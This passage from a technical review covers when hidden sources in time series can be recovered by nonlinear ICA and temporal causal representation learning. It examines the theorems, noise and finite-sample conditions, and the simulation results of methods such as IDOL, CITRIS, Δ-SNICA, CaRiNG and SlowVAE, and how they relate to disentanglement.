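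In the second stage, the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities may change with the regime as well as with the past. Gaussian innovations can then qualify even if their variance is constant within each regime. However, the values of 1/σₖ² must vary separately between regimes, which requires at least n + 1 regimes. Wang and colleagues needed only two regimes because their proof uses the Gaussian form of the noise more directly.

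The resulting method, NCTRL, did well in simulations:

| Data | NCTRL | TDRL | Hidden Markov method | Regimes NCTRL labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler mixture | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 90% |
| More complex mixture | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Video of a simulated cart and pole | 0.96 | 0.85 | not tested | 79% |

In the cart-and-pole videos, the two sources were the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, and the regimes differed in gravity, masses and noise. Song and colleagues also applied NCTRL to a video of a mouse, and the method divided the video into active and inactive phases. The phases look right, but the true sources were not known, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

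Real regimes need not follow a Markov chain, and a successor method, CtrlNS, doesn't require them to. In *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) assume instead that the transitions are sparse, and prove that both the regime changes and the sources can be identified under this assumption.

### Influence within a time step

When a person's hip moves, the knee moves with it, and no realistic sampling rate separates the two movements. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, allow such instantaneous influences if the pattern of influence is sparse. They describe the pattern by a Markov network, an undirected graph with an edge between two variables if they remain dependent when all the others are known. If two variables have no edge between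 them, the mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to those variables is zero. The proof uses these zeros where TDRL uses full independence given the past.

Suppose that s₁ and s₂ share an edge and have no other neighbours. If an analyst replaces s₁ with s₁ − s₂ and keeps s₂, the new pair still has one edge, so the error cannot be detected from the network. Now suppose the network also includes the previous value of s₁, which affects s₁ but is not linked to s₂. Since s₁ is the sum of the two new coordinates, the previous value is linked to both of them, so the new network has one more edge than the true one.

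The general condition is that no source has what the paper calls an intimate neighbour, a neighbour that also shares an edge with every other neighbour of that source. Under this condition, every such replacement creates an extra edge, and the solution with the fewest edges recovers the sources coordinate by coordinate. In a chain s₁ – s₂ – s₃ at a single moment, s₂ is an intimate neighbour of both s₁ and s₃. If an earlier value were linked only to s₁ and a later value only to s₃, s₂ would no longer be an intimate neighbour of either, so under the theorem, neighbouring time steps can make the present one identifiable.

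Preferring fewer edges is safer here than in the Gaussian example, because the theorem also requires the past to change the derivatives of the log-density in enough separate ways, with one additional requirement for each edge. Every alternative solution then contains all the edges of the true network, so no false solution is sparser. Additive Gaussian innovations of constant variance violate this condition, as they did in TDRL, so a sparser false solution is no longer ruled out.

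These edges have no direction, but a further theorem shows that their directions can be identified if any two sources linked at the same moment have different causes in the past. Suppose that a past value affects s₁ but has no direct effect on s₂. If s₁ influences s₂, the past value and s₂ are dependent, but they become independent once s₁ and any other common causes are known. If s₂ influences s₁, knowing s₁ makes them dependent. The two cases can therefore be distinguished, so the whole graph is identifiable.

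Li, Shen and colleagues tested their method, IDOL, on six simulated datasets with 3 to 16 sources. The MCC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on the five datasets that satisfied the sparsity condition, and 0.79 on the one with dense influences. With 16 sources, IDOL scored 0.97 and TDRL 0.59, but with three sources they scored 0.96 and 0.94, and even an autoencoder that ignored time scored 0.85. Two other methods need information about interventions or about groups of observed variables, and the researchers gave them random information instead, so the comparison was unfair to them.

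IDOL also forecast human movement more accurately than most competing methods, but this does not show that its sources are the joints. The paper lists high-dimensional series as a limitation.

### Known interventions

An experimenter who can act on the system has another source of information. In *CITRIS* (2022), Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues assume that each time step has a label listing the hidden variables that someone has just intervened on. The variables may influence one another from one step to the next, but not within a step, and the rules governing this influence stay the same throughout. Each variable may have several dimensions, such as the three coordinates of an object's position.

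The label works like an auxiliary variable that affects only some of the sources. If an engineer sometimes brakes one gear and sometimes another, the changes can be used to tell which part of the representation belongs to which gear. According to a survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), this information is lost if the interventions always affect two variables together, or never affect either. Even with suitable interventions, CITRIS recovers only the "minimal causal variables", the parts that respond to intervention. If braking changes a gear's speed but not its temperature, the two may not be in the same part of the representation.

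iCITRIS, an extension of CITRIS, allows sources to influence one another within a time step. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that iCITRIS requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes. CITRIS also works with interventions that only change how a variable responds to its causes.

CITRIS and its variants performed well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) then tested it on a physical system whose true factors were known. The researchers generated the factors from a temporal causal process, and CITRIS failed to recover them. It also failed when they replaced the real measurements and images with synthetic ones, so imperfections in the real data cannot fully explain the failure. The researchers could not find the exact cause, but they noted that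 CITRIS has many components that interact during training.

### Sources with different temporal roles

Some hidden sources influence what happens later, and others do not. In a meeting, a budget limit may shape every later decision, while a joke affects only the moment. In *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow*, Li, Zhang and Zheng (2026) divide the observed variables into groups, such as each participant's remarks. For each source, they try to determine which groups express it, whether the past influences it, and whether it influences the next step.

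When sources influence one another, the matrix Ξ from the two-moment proof is no longer diagonal. Its rows correspond to current sources and its columns to previous ones. A row of zeros means that the previous values of the sources don't affect that source, and a column of zeros means that the source doesn't affect the current value of any source. The slopes of the mixing function show which groups express each source. Under suitable conditions, all three properties can be matched to the same source. This is weaker than coordinate-wise recovery, because sources with the same role may still be mixed with one another.

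Like mechanism sparsity, the theory relies on choosing the simplest model that fits. The learned model cannot have more links between sources and groups than the true one, or more sources that receive influence from the past or pass it on, but the number of arrows between sources is not limited. The theory also requires Ξ to vary enough with the next state when the present state is fixed. With additive Gaussian innovations of constant variance, Ξ does not depend on the next state, so this condition fails whenever there is more than one arrow.

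In simulations with six sources and three groups, the method, RoleTrace, found the complete role of 85% of the sources, compared with 71% for the best of the other methods and simplified versions. In a smaller test with four sources, the researchers found complete roles for 95% of the sources when they matched estimated and true sources on all three aspects together, and for 46% to 70% when they matched them on one aspect alone. When they weakened the theorem's conditions one at a time, using exact derivatives to rule out estimation error, accuracy fell from 100% to between 50% and 75%.

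The real data came from 118 design meetings with four participants each. The researchers predicted the next speaker from only a few coordinates of the representation. The four coordinates with the strongest outgoing influence gave 45.9% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for four random ones. A simpler selection rule based on the same learned dynamics reached 45.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Better prediction suggests that these coordinates carry information forward, but the true roles in a meeting are unknown.

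### Can an analyst check the conditions?

Yao and colleagues call their assumptions "generally testable". An analyst can test whether the estimated innovations are independent of one another and of the past. If they are not, either the model is wrong or the training has failed. But the estimated sources may be wrong even when the innovations are independent, as the rotated Gaussian series show.

The linear-independence condition concerns the true sources, which the analyst cannot see, but the proof treats the true and learned sources alike, so it also works if the learned sources satisfy the condition instead. If a model fits the data and its learned densities satisfy the condition, then any other set of sources that fits the data and is independent given the past must match the learned set coordinate by coordinate. With Gaussian innovations, for example, the analyst can check whether the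 learned values of 1/σₖ² and mₖ/σₖ² vary separately with the past. If they vary only slightly, a finite recording may leave the answer uncertain.

Such an exchange cannot establish that the true sources are independent given the past. Suppose that two parts receive simultaneous Gaussian shocks of variance 1, whose correlation ρ(v) depends on the past. The shocks to the sum and the difference of the two vibrations are then independent given the past, with variances 2 + 2ρ(v) and 2 − 2ρ(v). These variances change differently, so the sum and the difference can satisfy the linear-independence condition and pass every check, even though neither is the vibration of a single part.

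Faster sampling may reveal the problem. If the correlation arises because one part quickly affects the other, it should shrink as the readings get closer together. Correlation caused by a shock that hits both parts at once will remain at any sampling rate, so an engineer would need to know from the gearbox's design whether such shocks occur.

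## What survives noise, lost information and limited data?

The theorems so far assume that the sensors add no noise, that each reading determines the sources, and that the analyst has unlimited data. Temporal dependence helps when either of the first two assumptions fails. It distinguishes a signal from noise that is independent over time, and earlier readings can supply information that the current one lacks. Theorists know much less about how much data the methods need.

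### Separating signal from noise

Suppose that the sensors add noise ε(t), so that

x(t) = z(t) + ε(t), with z(t) = f(s(t)).

With noise, many different source values can produce the same reading, and the density-ratio identity fails. The iVAE theory allows for noise, but the analyst has to know its distribution. Hälvä and colleagues proved that the analyst doesn't need to know it if the noise is independent of the signal and drawn independently from the same distribution at each time. The noise can be correlated between sensors, as when one electrical disturbance reaches all of them, and its variance can be infinite.

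Noise at one moment carries no information about noise at the next, so anything that two readings have in common comes from the signal. For example, if the variances are finite, the covariance between x(t) and x(t−1) equals the covariance between z(t) and z(t−1). To recover the whole distribution, the proof uses the characteristic function φ(ω) = E[exp(iω·x)], which determines a distribution completely and turns sums of independent variables into products:

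φₓ(ω) = φ_z(ω) φ_ε(ω)

φₓ(ω, ω′) = φ_z(ω, ω′) φ_ε(ω) φ_ε(ω′)

The second line describes two readings at different times. Dividing it by the single-moment functions gives

φₓ(ω, ω′) / [φₓ(ω) φₓ(ω′)] = φ_z(ω, ω′) / [φ_z(ω) φ_z(ω′)]

wherever the denominators are not zero. The noise has cancelled, much as the volume factor cancelled in the density ratio.

Two different signals might still share this ratio. The proof extends their characteristic functions to complex ω and shows that these must have the same zeros. By a theorem of Hadamard, functions of this kind that have the same zeros and grow slowly enough differ only by a factor exp(Q(ω)), where Q is a polynomial of degree at most 2. The linear part of Q corresponds to moving a constant from the signal to the noise, which is harmless. The quadratic part corresponds to moving a Gaussian variable in the same way.

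The theorem therefore has three conditions on the signal:

1. **Tails.** The probability that ‖z(t)‖ exceeds r is at most A exp(−B rᶜ), for some positive constants A and B and some c > 3/2.
2. **Non-degeneracy.** For every complex vector η, the conditional expectation E[exp(η·z(t)) | z(t−1)] is nonzero for at least some values of z(t−1).
3. **No Gaussian component.** No weighted sum η·z(t) has the same distribution as w + g, where g is a Gaussian variable with positive variance and w is independent of it.

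The first condition is strict enough to rule out some Laplace sources, since a Laplace distribution has c = 1, while a Gaussian has c = 2. Readings in the toy gearbox grow in proportion to the vibrations, so the theorem does not cover autoregressive vibrations with Laplace innovations, rounded or not. But if the sensors saturate, z is bounded and the condition holds for any source.

A signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability illustrates the second condition. If consecutive values have correlation ρ, the conditional expectation is cosh η + ρ z(t−1) sinh η. This is zero at both values of z(t−1) only if cosh η and ρ sinh η are both zero, which is impossible if ρ ≠ 0 because cosh²η − sinh²η = 1. If ρ = 0, the expectation is zero at η = iπ/2, and the analyst could then attribute the entire signal to the noise.

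The third condition allows Gaussian noise, but the signal must not have a Gaussian component that could be confused with it. Suppose that one sensor records a Gaussian autoregressive signal with variance 1 and ρ = 0.5, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Any signal variance between 2/3 and 2 fits the recording equally well, with the noise making up the rest. A bounded signal never has a Gaussian component. Hälvä and colleagues say that the condition cannot hold in the Gaussian case, but this seems too strict for Gaussian sources, since saturating sensors would turn them into a bounded signal.

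Once the distribution of z is known, the noise-free theorem from the same paper applies, and the analyst can recover the unmixing function coordinate by coordinate. The exact source values at each time remain uncertain, because a noisy reading is compatible with a range of values and neighbouring readings can only narrow that range.

Noise with memory, such as mains hum or slow sensor drift, is a more serious problem because it would count as part of the signal under this argument. The argument also doesn't cover noise that grows with the signal.

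### A switching model for noisy recordings

To apply the theory, Hälvä and colleagues built a model called Δ-SNICA. Each source has its own hidden state, which follows a Markov chain, and a vector y that follows

y(t) = Bₖ y(t−1) + bₖ + εₖ(t)

while the source is in state k. The source is the first entry of y, and the other entries allow it to depend on more of its past. A vibration might oscillate in one state and settle towards its mean in the other.

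The exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible path of the sources and states. The method instead maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, using an approximation in which the sources are independent of one another, and of the states, given the readings. It has four steps:

1. An encoder network converts each reading into Gaussian-shaped evidence about each source.
2. Forward and backward passes through the recording, similar to those of a Kalman filter, combine this evidence with the dynamics.
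3. Similar passes update the probabilities of the hidden states. The algorithm alternates between this step and the previous one until the estimates settle.
4. A gradient step adjusts the encoder, the dynamics and a decoder network that represents f.

Hälvä and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure has no guarantee of consistency, so it might not find the true sources even with unlimited data.

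They simulated recordings of 100,000 time steps, with three sources and 12 sensors or six sources and 24 sensors. (A figure caption gives six and 12 sources, but the main text and appendix give three and six.) Each source had one state that pulled it strongly towards its mean and one in which it oscillated. At each step, it stayed in its current state with probability 0.99. The mixing networks had one to five layers. They trained each model from 20 starting points and kept the one with the highest lower bound or likelihood.

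Δ-SNICA recovered the sources better than both an iVAE that received the true hidden states and the hidden Markov version of the innovation method of Morioka and colleagues. The innovation method does not model sensor noise. It also cannot handle more sensors than sources, so the researchers first reduced the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the linear combinations with the most variance. In a further test with three sources, three sensors and three mixing layers, the average MCC was about 0.7 for Δ-SNICA and about 0.4 for the innovation method. Even 0.7 is far from full recovery, although Δ-SNICA improved considerably with longer recordings.

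The simulations do not test recovery under an unknown noise distribution, because the noise was Gaussian in both the simulated data and the fitted model. The innovations in the switching model are also Gaussian, so a linear mixture of the sources has a Gaussian component. The noise theorem therefore does not cover the one-layer simulations.

The researchers also used the fitted models to remove noise from the readings. The iVAE and a linear state-space model did this well despite recovering the sources less accurately. Clean reconstructed vibrations therefore don't show that a model has found the right sources.

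The test on real data used magnetic recordings of brain activity from ten resting volunteers, with 204 channels and five minutes per person. Δ-SNICA extracted five sources with two states each. A linear classifier then used these sources as features to tell whether a volunteer in a separate session was receiving sounds or images, and the researchers always tested it on a person left out of its training. Features from Δ-SNICA gave consistently higher accuracy than those from two versions of the innovation method. States lasted 0.8 to 7 seconds on average, and the researchers interpret the two states as activity and inactivity. But they had fixed the number of states at two, and the true sources were unknown.

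The data preparation also conflicts with the noise theorem. The researchers filtered the recordings to keep frequencies between 4 and 30 Hz. Each filtered value combines readings from several times, so even memoryless sensor noise becomes correlated over time.

### When the number of sensors differs from the number of sources

The theory easily accommodates extra sensors. With two sources and three sensors, the noise-free readings lie on a curved surface in three-dimensional space. Hälvä and colleagues require f to be a one-to-one map onto this surface, smooth in both directions. Near any point, two coordinates are enough to describe the surface, and their volume factors cancel as before. The rest of the two-moment proof concerns only the map from the true sources to the estimated ones, so extra sensors do not affect it.

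Reducing the data linearly can destroy this one-to-one relationship. Suppose one source s ranges from 0 to 270 degrees and two sensors record cos s and sin s. Every value of s gives a different pair of readings. But the pairs form three quarters of a circle, and projecting them onto any line makes some of them coincide. Compressing the readings to one dimension with PCA would therefore lose information that the sensors captured.

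If one reading does not determine the sources even with all the sensors, earlier readings may help. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *CaRiNG*, allow the current reading to depend on earlier source values,

x(t) = g(s(t), s(t−1), …, s(t−r)),

and assume that some function m of recent readings gives the current sources exactly:

s(t) = m(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−μ)).

For example, suppose each reading x(t) combines a new vibration s(t) with a fading echo, so that x(t) = s(t) + ½x(t−1). We cannot separate the two from the current reading alone, but we can recover the vibration by subtracting half the previous reading: s(t) = x(t) − ½x(t−1).

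The sources may influence one another, under essentially the same conditions as in TDRL. The data then determine the sources but not g. The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary coordinate-wise recovery. Each estimate follows a single source, but the theorem allows its scale to change with the recent readings, so an engineer could not safely compare the estimated size of a vibration at two different times.

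An unmixing function that uses earlier readings might return the Darmois ranks described earlier. CaRiNG makes this less likely by requiring the estimated sources at the current and previous r times to reproduce the current reading. Ranks computed from the whole past generally can't do this, because the reading that corresponds to a given rank depends on what happened earlier.

The condition on m is demanding when there are fewer sensors than sources. Suppose two sensors record three sources, each of which receives an independent innovation at every step. Given the past, the three current values vary freely in three dimensions, and no smooth function can recover them from two new numbers. Exact recovery therefore requires at least one source, or some combination of the sources, to be exactly predictable from the past. For example, the position of a car hidden behind a lorry can be recovered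 exactly from earlier frames if the car moves at constant speed, but can only be guessed if the driver may brake at random.

Chen and colleagues compared CaRiNG with other methods in two simulations. In the first, two sensors recorded three sources. In the second, the readings also depended on earlier source values. The table shows the MCC.

| Method | Two sensors, three sources | Delayed mixing |
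|---|---|---|
| CaRiNG | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Sequential variational autoencoder | 0.750 | 0.847 |
| TDRL | 0.627 | 0.837 |
| PCL | 0.507 | 0.489 |

In the first simulation, TDRL's estimate of the missing source had a correlation of only 0.03 with the true one. The sequential autoencoder, which has no identifiability guarantee, did better because it used earlier readings. CaRiNG's high score shows that past readings contained much of the missing information. But the theorem does not explain the score unless something in the simulated sources was exactly predictable.

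Chen and colleagues also used CaRiNG to answer multiple-choice questions about traffic videos, in which vehicles often hide one another. Accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 37.3% for TDRL and 36.3% for the underlying question-answering system without either method. Earlier frames evidently helped, but the true sources in these videos are unknown.

### How much data is enough?

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived an error bound for the auxiliary-variable method. They measure error by γ, the list of mixed second derivatives ∂²sₖ/∂h₁∂h₂ of the true sources with respect to two estimated ones, which are all zero if each true source depends on a single estimate. Their bound has the form

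average of ‖γ‖² ≤ (C / σ*²) · √(c/√N + ν),

where N is the number of samples and ν measures how far the best available network falls short of the ideal classifier. If ν is zero, the bound falls in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If ν is positive, more data cannot reduce the bound below a fixed level. A larger network reduces ν but increases c.

The rate is slow because the proof has to differentiate the classifier's score. The bound on the mean squared error of the score falls as 1/√N, so a typical error is proportional to N^(−1/4). Estimating a mixed derivative from score values a distance h apart divides this error by h², but also adds an error proportional to h². With the best choice of h, the error in the derivative is proportional to the square root of the error in the score, which is N^(−1/8), so the squared error is proportional to N^(−1/4). This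 is an upper limit on the error, and a method may learn faster in practice.

The quantity σ*, the smallest singular value of the matrix of difference vectors, measures by how wide a margin the variability condition holds. It is zero when the condition fails. In the earlier example with two rounded Laplace sources and five segments, the condition holds, but this singular value is only about 0.024 when both sources are at 1, which makes the factor 1/σ*² about 1,700. The constant C also grows exponentially with the largest score that the network can produce, so for many networks the bound will be too loose to suggest a sample size.

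The error measure γ does not detect linear mixtures. If s₁ = h₁ + h₂, the mixed second derivative is zero even though s₁ depends on both estimates. The equations in the proof also contain products of slopes, which would reveal such a mixture, and the same argument seems to bound these products too.

In simulations with two sources, Lyu and Fu varied the width of the network from 4 to 512 units per layer. When the auxiliary variable was a time segment, the estimates improved up to a width of 64 and then worsened. When it was a second recording, they began to worsen at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 with 10,000. These results agree with the predicted trade-off between flexibility and complexity, but two sample sizes are too few to test the predicted rate.

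The bound also assumes independent samples, but consecutive readings of a source with memory carry overlapping information. For estimating the mean of an autoregressive source with ρ = 0.9, for example, 10,000 readings are as informative as about 530 independent ones. The dependence that makes PCL possible therefore also reduces the amount of new information in a recording of a given length.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a much more favourable answer, also for independent samples with an auxiliary variable. For d sources, the stated number of samples needed to reach an MCC of 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

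(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, between the source distributions at two values of the auxiliary variable. Halving the error would then take only four times as much data.

The proof does not support this formula. A positive Δ does not make the sources identifiable. If only the means of Gaussian sources change, Δ is positive, but no amount of data can reveal a rotation. The derivation also contains a term proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of samples, and drops it without justification. With that term, the required sample size would grow as 1/ε⁴. The matching lower bound depends on the difficulty of finding the sources' signs, which do not affect the MCC.

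The simulations do not support the formula either. It predicted that the error would fall by a factor of about 4.5 as the number of samples rose from 500 to 10,000, but the fitted trend fell by only about 0.4% in the most favourable of the nine training configurations designed to investigate the problem. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to imperfect training, but even when training started near the true solution, the error fell only from 0.576 to 0.513. One experiment gave an error of 0.10 for ten sources and 5,000 samples, while another with the same number of sources, samples and Δ gave errors between 0.53 and 0.65. The paper's rule of thumb, 500d/Δ samples for an error of 0.10, is therefore not a safe guide for planning a recording.

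### Conditions that barely hold

An identifiability condition either holds or fails, but one that barely holds can be useless when the recording is finite. For example, the two-state source described earlier fluctuates around −1 or 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Hälvä and colleagues show that it meets the condition even if the states switch almost at random.

| Probability of staying in the same state | Correlation of consecutive values | ξ(−1, 1) | ψ(−1, 1) |
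|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.018 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.91 |

In the second row, the correlation between consecutive values is no larger than its standard error in a recording of 10,000 readings. The analyst could hardly tell the series from independent draws, for which every stirring map gives an equally good solution.

Dependence that is strong but nearly Gaussian causes a milder failure. An example is the earlier autoregressive source with ρ = 0.7, whose innovations have log-density −k√(k² + u²). Their excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, falls from about 1.9 at k = 1 to 0.03 at k = 10. Even an analyst who could observe the innovations directly would need about 27,000 of them to reduce the standard error of the estimated kurtosis to 0.03. As with Gaussian sources, the likely result is a linear mixture, which the analyst can still separate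 if the sources' autocorrelations differ.

The same reasoning suggests what happens when an assumption is slightly false. In the two-moment proof, the equation (mᵢ − λⱼ) Jᵢⱼ = 0 makes the unwanted slopes Jᵢⱼ vanish. If the sources are slightly dependent on one another, or the analyst estimates the density ratio imperfectly, the right-hand side becomes a small error e instead of zero, and

Jᵢⱼ ≈ e / (mᵢ − λⱼ).

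A small error e does little damage when the λ values are far apart but much more when they nearly coincide. For u = (0, 0) and v = (2, 1), the two λ values differ by about 13 when k = 1 but by only 0.04 when k = 10, so the same error does over 300 times as much damage in the second case. In the auxiliary-variable method, a small σ* magnifies errors similarly.

This estimate assumes that the error is small in both the density and the derivatives of the log-density. A fine ripple in a density can have large derivatives even when it is almost invisible in a histogram.

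An estimate can also have a small average error but large errors for some source values. Lyu and Fu's bound applies to the error averaged over the distribution of the data, so an estimate can satisfy it and still be badly wrong for source values that seldom occur. If a gearbox runs normally for almost the entire recording, there may be enough data to separate its ordinary vibrations but very little to show how the sensors mix the violent vibrations that accompany a fault.

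## When is a recovered representation disentangled or interpretable?

If a recording is long enough and the sources meet every condition of an identifiability theorem, each recovered coordinate follows one source. An engineer may still not recognise those sources or be able to read their values directly from the coordinates.

### Three separate claims

A representation is identifiable if the data determine it up to a stated set of transformations. It is disentangled if each coordinate follows one factor of the process that generated the data. It is interpretable if a person can understand what each coordinate means.

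Principal component analysis (PCA) can give a representation that is identifiable but neither disentangled nor interpretable. Suppose two independent gear vibrations of equal variance reach two sensors as x₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ and x₂ = ½s₁ + s₂. The directions of greatest and least variance are the sum and the difference of the readings, so every analyst with enough data will find the same two components, up to sign. But one is proportional to s₁ + s₂ and the other to s₁ − s₂, so each depends equally on both gears. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also uses PCA as an example of a method whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

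The paper calls a representation disentangled if it matches the true factors up to reordering and an invertible function of each factor (coordinate-wise recovery). Earlier machine learning work used the word for statistically independent coordinates. Researchers moved away from that usage because independent coordinates can still mix the factors, as the Darmois construction shows.

Even a perfectly disentangled representation may not contain the concepts that people use. Suppose a camera films a pedestrian on flat ground, and the pedestrian's distance from the camera and sideways position are the independent source series. A viewer would probably describe the image by the figure's size, height in the frame and horizontal position. As the pedestrian approaches, the figure grows and moves down the frame, so distance controls both its size and its height. Its horizontal position in the image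 depends on both sources. A method that recovered the two sources exactly would give none of these three concepts its own coordinate.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) notes that few people could describe the biological processes that cause a ripe apple's appearance, while "redness" is easy to understand even though it causes nothing. The paper therefore treats interpretability as a relation between a representation and a particular person. That person must be able to use the names of their own concepts for the representation's coordinates without changing what the names mean.

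Sometimes more than one list of factors is correct. Joshi and colleagues describe a resistor whose temperature T determines its resistance R, and whose voltage is V = IR for a current I. All four quantities are real and measurable, but only two can vary freely. A representation of T and I is enough to determine the other two quantities, and so is a representation of R and V. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats the "true" variables as reference points for describing which distinctions an analyst can recover, rather than as a privileged list of concepts.

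The opposite mistake is to find a convincing interpretation for a representation that the data do not determine. If another model fits the data equally well with different coordinates, the choice of which coordinates to name is arbitrary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem underlies many failures in interpretability research, and recommends describing the whole set of equally good explanations instead of reporting just one.

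### Disentanglement without time

Much of the early work on disentanglement treated images as unordered samples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised disentanglement from such samples is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexamples, like the stirring map, scramble independent hidden variables without changing the distribution of the images. The scrambling can make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere.

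Despite the theorem, a method can still work in practice if its built-in biases happen to suit the data. To find out whether existing methods had such biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, most of which encourage the hidden variables to be independent. They used seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. With six settings of the main penalty and 50 random seeds for each, they trained more than 12,000 models.

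The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

An analyst without labels would need some way to pick out the lucky runs. Reconstruction error and other quantities that can be computed without labels were not reliable guides. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a setting where labels were available and transferring it. They counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model:

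| Where the chosen setting was tested | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

The result in the last row is little better than a coin toss. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later prediction task. Few of the models were well disentangled, which weakens this finding.

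Temporal dependence can expose such scrambled solutions, as it did with the stirring map. Locatello and colleagues named temporal structure as a promising way forward, and Hälvä and colleagues present dependence over time as an assumption that makes disentanglement well defined. Researchers still need to check whether natural data satisfy that assumption.

### Sparse changes in natural video

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, made such a check using outlines of objects from two video collections, one from YouTube and one filmed for self-driving car research (KITTI). For more than 300,000 pairs of frames, they measured how much the object's area and its horizontal and vertical position changed. They fitted each set of changes with a density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), where Δ is the change. The shape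 α is 2 for a Gaussian and 1 for a Laplace distribution, and smaller values mean more near-zero changes and more large jumps.

| Videos | α for area | α for horizontal position | α for vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| KITTI | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

All six values are far from Gaussian. With α = 0.5, about 28% of changes are smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. About 1% are larger than four standard deviations, compared with 0.006%.

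Sparse changes in each factor do not by themselves determine the axes. Suppose everything moves quickly in some clips and slowly in others, and the steps within each clip are Gaussian and equally likely in every direction. Pooled over all clips, the changes in each factor have heavy tails, yet rotating the factors leaves the joint distribution of these changes the same. The theory rules out this case by assuming that the factors change independently, but Klindt and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold in the videos.

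Their model describes a pair of frames. The earlier hidden values z′ are independent standard normals, and the step from z′ to z has a density proportional to exp(−λδ(z, z′)), where

δ(z, z′) = Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ′|^α, with α < 2.

The theorem states that if a learned model has the correct α and λ and reproduces the distribution of image pairs, then it recovers the hidden variables up to order and sign. To see why, let h map the true variables to the learned ones. Both sets follow the same model, and comparing their log-densities gives

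λ [δ(z, z′) − δ(h(z), h(z′))] = ½ [‖z‖² − ‖h(z)‖²].

Setting z′ = z makes the left-hand side zero, so h preserves lengths. The right-hand side is then always zero, so h also preserves δ. Because it preserves the normal density as well, its Jacobian J has a determinant of 1 or −1. Now move z a small distance along axis k. Since δ does not change, the entries of column k must satisfy

Σᵢ |Jᵢₖ|^α = 1.

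With α < 2, the sum of the squared entries is then at most 1, and it equals 1 only if a single entry is nonzero. By Hadamard's inequality, the absolute value of the determinant is at most the product of the column lengths, so every column must have length 1. Each column therefore has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. If α were 2, δ would be the squared Euclidean distance, and any rotation would preserve it.

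The published proof first uses the Mazur–Ulam theorem to show that h is affine. That theorem requires distances that come from norms, and δ does not come from a norm when α is below 1, the range found in the videos. The gap seems easy to repair for smooth h, because the argument about the columns applies at each point separately and continuity prevents the order and signs from changing between points.

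This result is stronger than the coordinate-wise recovery of the 2017 theorem, but it requires the analyst to know much more: the distribution of the starting values and the exact shape and rate of the steps. It also covers step distributions with a sharp peak, which the 2017 theorem excludes.

### How SlowVAE performed

Klindt and colleagues built this model into a variational autoencoder called SlowVAE. Like slow feature analysis, it favours representations that change little between frames, but it penalises the absolute change instead of the squared change. They fixed α at 1 for convenience, although they estimated it at about 0.5 from the videos. They used the same settings for every dataset.

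They compared it with PCL and with Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images that share some factors. They also tested a version of their own model with Gaussian steps, using six penalty strengths. The table gives the MCC in percent, averaged over ten seeds. For the Gaussian version, it shows the best of the six results.

| Data | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE | Gaussian steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
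| Simple shapes, artificial Laplace steps | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 |
| Simple shapes, steps from YouTube | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| KITTI pedestrian outlines, 0.05 s apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| KITTI pedestrian outlines, 0.15 s apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

SlowVAE clearly outperformed the two existing methods only in the last row. In its best model there, three coordinates had correlations of 0.95, 0.81 and 0.95 with vertical position, horizontal position and size. None of the three methods did well on the simple shapes with natural steps.

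The comparison with Gaussian steps is the most direct test of the theory. On the simple shapes, Gaussian steps lowered the score by 14 to 18 points, as the theorem predicts. On real pedestrian outlines, the gap was 3 points or less, well within the variation between seeds. Choosing the best of six results favors the Gaussian version, but the evidence that sparse steps matter is weakest on the most natural data.

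Klindt and colleagues also tested how much the dependence between factors matters. They removed it by taking the horizontal step from one clip and the vertical step from another, which kept each factor's changes sparse. SlowVAE did not improve significantly. In a version of the data with discrete positions and sizes, three of seven scores were better with the dependence left in. The independence assumption therefore seems less critical in practice than in the proof, at least for these simple images.

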